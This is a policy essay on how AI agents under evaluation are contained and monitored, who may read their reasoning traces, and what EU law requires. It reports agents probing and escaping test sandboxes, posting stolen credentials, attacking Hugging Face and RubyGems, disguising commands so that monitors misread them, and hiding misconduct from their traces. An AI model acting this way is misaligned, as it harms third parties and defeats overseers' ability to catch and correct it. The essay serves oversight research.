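In these incidents, AISI connected its agents to the internet on purpose, Anthropic did so by mistake, and OpenAI's agents got through a barrier meant to stop them. Once connected, an agent under test can contact strangers, publish code or use a leaked password just as a deployed one can. The people it affects have not agreed to take part, and the damage is just as great even if the agent was only trying to pass a test.

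A test can be riskier than a deployment in some respects. Evaluators often remove safeguards, set tasks at the edge of what the model can do, and let it keep trying for a long time. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. In its preliminary experiments, giving the model the standing instructions and software of a commercial product cut its tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Tests also usually have no customer waiting for the result who might notice a problem.

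Evaluators should therefore decide how thoroughly to inspect based on what an agent could reach if containment failed, since intended access was a poor guide in two of the three cases. AISI (2026) similarly concluded that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A test that requires internet access belongs in the same tier as a live system with the same access and the same safeguards switched off.

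### Blocking an action or reading about it later

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much a short delay can matter. Agents first obtained confidential data from the company's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. By 05:04 they had posted working credentials on the message board, and at 16:07 they first ran commands on the servers. If OpenAI's new procedure had been in force, the monitor had flagged the activity at once, and staff had needed the full hour to be notified and pause the run, they would have stopped the agents at 05:38. That would have been 34 minutes too late to keep the credentials off the board, but more than ten hours before the first commands.

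A quick alert can limit an incident that unfolds over hours, but it can't prevent the first harmful step. To prevent that step, a monitor has to hold the action until it has finished checking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier of this kind, which looks for agents that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

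Holding an action for review is most worthwhile when the action can't be undone. Reviewing it afterwards can only prevent a repeat, because by the time anyone reads the transcript, a stranger may have acted on a message, other people may have copied a published password, or users may have installed a malicious code change.

Few of an agent's actions are like this, so checking only those adds little delay. In the earlier example, checking all 100 actions for two seconds each added about three minutes. If only six of them contact anything outside the sandbox, checking those six adds 12 seconds. The evaluator could then have a strong monitor read the recent reasoning before each of the six, and hold the most serious for a person to review. The check should happen where traffic leaves the sandbox, because some of OpenAI's agents had learned to make one command look like another.

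A real-time monitor that judges one action at a time can't detect a trend that develops over months, even if it judges every action correctly. OpenAI found such a trend only because it had kept traces from the training of the model that led the attack. Out-of-bounds probing of computer systems had become more common as training went on, and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. In some tasks the model had earned a reward for such behaviour, and training had reinforced it. OpenAI is now using these findings to change how it trains later models.

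## Who may see raw traces

METR's investigators could examine why agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI let them read the raw traces. But customers and most evaluators can inspect only what a provider shows them, and the leading American developers normally show a summary or nothing.

### What providers show

According to its developer documentation, OpenAI keeps raw reasoning hidden and returns a summary if the customer asks for one. Google offers "thought summaries" of Gemini's reasoning on similar terms. Anthropic also provides summaries, along with the encrypted copy described earlier. METR found a smaller gain with summarised traces, which suggests that customers lose something by getting only summaries.

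A company that runs an open model on its own machines can read the model's full reasoning. When OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in 2025, it left the raw traces visible but advised developers not to show them directly to users, because the traces might contain false or harmful material.

Some outside evaluators see more of a model's reasoning than customers do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several organisations testing GPT-5 could read its traces directly, which helped them look for scheming and deliberate underperformance. METR also read raw traces from the developers that took part in its pilot risk assessment in early 2026. Google DeepMind has said only that it may grant such access when doing so is proportionate to a specific purpose.

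### Why developers withhold raw traces

A trace can reveal more about a person than they chose to tell the model. Someone who asks for help with a letter requesting flexible hours may give enough hints for the model to infer that they are pregnant or ill. The model may leave this guess out of the letter, but it stays in the trace. The trace of an agent with access to a mailbox can also include messages from people who have never used the product. Removing names may not help if the remaining details identify the person. In *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments could regulate AI in use, Ansari (2026) notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

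Privacy is a good reason to keep real users' traces from the public and to limit what evaluators read. It is a weaker reason to withhold a trace from the customer who supplied the data, and it hardly applies to traces from tests with invented users.

Developers also fear that competitors will copy their models. A trace contains the working as well as the answer, which makes it valuable training material. In early 2025, "s1: Simple test-time scaling" reported that an existing open model, trained on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition maths. The open model probably had most of the necessary skill already, but the result shows how little text a competitor may need. A provider that gave raw traces to every paying customer couldn't easily stop one of them from collecting 1,000 traces.

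An evaluator who reads traces on the developer's premises and can't take copies away poses much less of this risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that training data of this kind is sensitive mainly when shared in bulk, so developers could let evaluators inspect samples. They also suggest vetting evaluators and making them wait before they can work for a competitor.

One safety reason for not publishing traces, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that public attention would put developers under pressure to tidy them. If newspapers regularly quoted a model's most alarming thoughts, its developer would have a commercial reason to train such passages away. Baker and colleagues' experiments showed that this kind of training can remove a model's admissions of misconduct without stopping the misconduct. The developer's own monitors would then lose evidence too. A product team could cause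 the same damage unintentionally when responding to complaints about rude or disturbing traces.

A public summary avoids much of the pressure to make the original trace presentable, since the developer can edit the summary instead. That pressure is no reason to keep evaluators from reading the original in confidence, though some of it may return if they publish striking quotations.

Traces can also contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer, such as a step in making a weapon. This is a reason to choose readers carefully, but the people who test whether a model has such knowledge may need to see these traces.

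### The case for outside checks

Developers already publish figures on how well they can monitor their models, but outsiders can't reproduce those figures without the traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Guest, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposed that developers give qualified outsiders access to traces and report four indicators. A revised version published in November (Davies and Bearman, 2026) made access one of the indicators. It also added details of the model's architecture, because a model that still writes a trace may no longer need it for difficult reasoning.

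The indicators were chosen from 21 candidates, scored on qualities such as how informative they were and how easily outsiders could verify them. The paper then audits what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026.

| Indicator | What developers would disclose | Result for all three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw traces and relevant architecture details, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
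| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the trace, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy) | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the trace reflects the model's computation | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitoring system | Partial |
| Uplift | How well monitors do with actions only, traces only and both | Full |

A trace can mislead in different ways, so checking its faithfulness takes several tests. Adding hints to the question can reveal whether a model reaches an answer for one reason and justifies it with another. Altering the trace shows whether the answer depends on it. Rewording the trace without changing its meaning can reveal a hidden code, because a model that relied on the exact words should then do worse.

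Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all the indicators is feasible because at least one developer has reported each of them. Their table supports this only if partial reports count. No developer has fully reported four of the five indicators, and a partial mark may mean a developer tested only one kind of task or disclosed only summaries. Even the full reports on uplift can't be compared fairly, because the three companies use different tasks and measures.

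Davies and Bearman's proposal wouldn't fully solve this, because buyers can't tell whose traces are more useful if each company chooses its own test. The proposal leaves that choice to developers partly so that they can't train their models to do well on one known benchmark. An outside evaluator with access to the traces could instead run a shared set of tests whose details stay secret, which would help buyers compare traces and make it harder for companies to cheat.

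Disclosure may not change what developers do. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor and released it despite considerable criticism. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve readable traces. The disclosure did let outsiders debate the decline in monitorability before any accident.

Raw text can also help readers check a developer's interpretation of it. Davies and Bearman mention an OpenAI report on misconduct by its agents. The report printed extracts from the agents' traces beside "plain-language interpretations", presumably because the originals were hard to follow. If OpenAI had published only the interpretations, readers would have had to trust its account of what the agents meant.

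In *Suspicious Minds*, an article on the website Lawfare, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that progress in capability can't come at the expense of scrutiny. Independent researchers later uncovered one of the incidents they mention, an attack in May by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

After an incident like that, an investigator needs to know whether the agent followed a bad instruction, misunderstood a good one, or knew the limit and crossed it. The answer affects who should pay and what should change. Often only the trace suggests which of these happened, and the company that may have to pay holds the trace. A court can order a company to hand over evidence, but not evidence that it never stored or has already deleted. For accountability, a duty to keep traces from high-stakes work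 may therefore matter more than a public right to read them.

A trace alone is still weak evidence of intent, because a company could present invalid excuses, like those Mythos 5 wrote, as proof of an honest mistake.

### What evaluators can read and publish

OpenAI's 2025 account of outside testing includes extracts from its contracts. Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and must get OpenAI's written approval before they publish. An unreleased model's outputs count as confidential, so an evaluator may be able to read a revealing trace but not quote it. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results.

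Redaction under such terms can be harmless. METR's Lucas Sato listed what the organisation had removed from its public report on GPT-5, including some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and said the removals didn't affect its conclusions or tone. Readers can't see the extracts, so they have to trust METR on this.

One remedy is to have someone compare the public and private versions. Anthropic gave METR its complete report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. The public can then learn whether a redaction is reasonable without learning what it covers.

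In 2026, some evaluators also began working inside developers' offices, starting with METR's trial at Anthropic in March. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues add that evidence can disappear during training. In OpenAI's o3, explicit reasoning about being evaluated rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of training. If a model later stops writing this reasoning, only traces from earlier versions will contain it.

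The arrangements announced in October and November differ a good deal in what they allow.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, with access similar to an employee's | Its risk assessments, without a veto by Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples of model versions, training and evaluation runs, and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to redaction and possible delay |
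| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and flagged behaviour, over four months | Two reports, including an account of what it could not assess |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, over six weeks | Its assessment of how good those evaluations are |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work progresses |

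Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Their access presumably includes raw traces, but six people can read only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of transcripts Anthropic's agents produce each week. They will depend on AI readers, as METR did at OpenAI.

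An early result shows the limits of publishing without a veto. On 5 November, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, METR reported on how quickly the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its conclusion and say how much evidence was missing, but outsiders could check very little of that conclusion. The report wasn't about reasoning traces, but developers could redact those in the same way.

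In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. On 16 November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four narrower pilots. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found them much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reached the same view but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this.

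Narrow access can still be useful if the evaluators choose what to read within it. METR may set its own priorities and design its own searches, but only within the training run that it and OpenAI have agreed on. This matters because a developer's selection can mislead, as METR's first set of Hugging Face transcripts did. Apollo Research will examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its developers' safeguards. This comes closest to testing whether OpenAI's traces are still reliable.

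Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unwelcome. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot.

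Charnock and colleagues recommend more than any of the OpenAI pilots provides. They want continuous assessments, access equal to that of employees doing similar work, and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers would have to give evaluators a specific reason for refusing any request for information, and evaluators would say whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. For deployed models, they suggest having AI graders process many transcripts to produce overall figures, while people read a smaller sample. This would protect privacy better than giving evaluators unrestricted access to users' conversations.

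None of this helps a customer whose agent has just made an expensive mistake. A customer could negotiate in advance for the provider to keep the raw trace for an agreed period and release it to an independent investigator after a serious incident. This would give the customer an answer in the few cases where it matters most, without the provider having to hand out traces in bulk.

### What the law requires

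The EU AI Act's record-keeping articles cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise.

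None of these articles mentions reasoning traces. A tool call or a rejected application is clearly an event, so an action record would probably satisfy most of Article 12. The text doesn't settle whether a trace must also be logged when a risk is visible nowhere else. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on a rented model can't log reasoning it never receives, and may not count as controlling an encrypted copy that it can't open.

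The first of these duties were to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Even then, they would not cover tests like those in the 2026 incidents, because a hacking evaluation of a general-purpose model isn't a listed high-risk use.

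The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models bears more directly on who may read traces. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Its provisions on monitoring after release also call for giving independent evaluators free access to the most capable released models, and to their chains of thought where available, unless a model is judged no riskier than one already assessed. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the audit checks whether they comply with the law's own requirements, and that needn't involve reading traces.

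Data protection law, by contrast, already limits what an organisation may keep. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows it to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep that data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires. The chance that traces might be useful one day is a poor justification for storing millions of private conversations. If the AI Act doesn't require traces, a company can't defend keeping them as a legal obligation under that Act. It needs another ground, usually a legitimate interest such as security, and has to weigh that interest against the privacy of the people whose data the traces contain.

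The GDPR can also help people get information out of a company. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data. If the company claimed that this would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see. The ruling didn't concern reasoning traces, and an unfaithful trace would make a poor explanation. But the ruling shows that claiming trade secrecy doesn't necessarily entitle a company to withhold information.

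The duty to limit personal data conflicts with recording full traces mainly in everyday consumer use, where the stakes of any one run are usually low. A provider could delete most of those traces within weeks, keep flagged ones for longer, and replace names with codes in any it keeps. Coded data still counts as personal data if someone can reverse the coding, so the provider would also have to restrict who can read it.

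Traces from a safety evaluation with invented users contain little personal data, so the GDPR gives a developer little reason to delete them quickly. The AI Act's six-month retention period would be too short for such tests, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.
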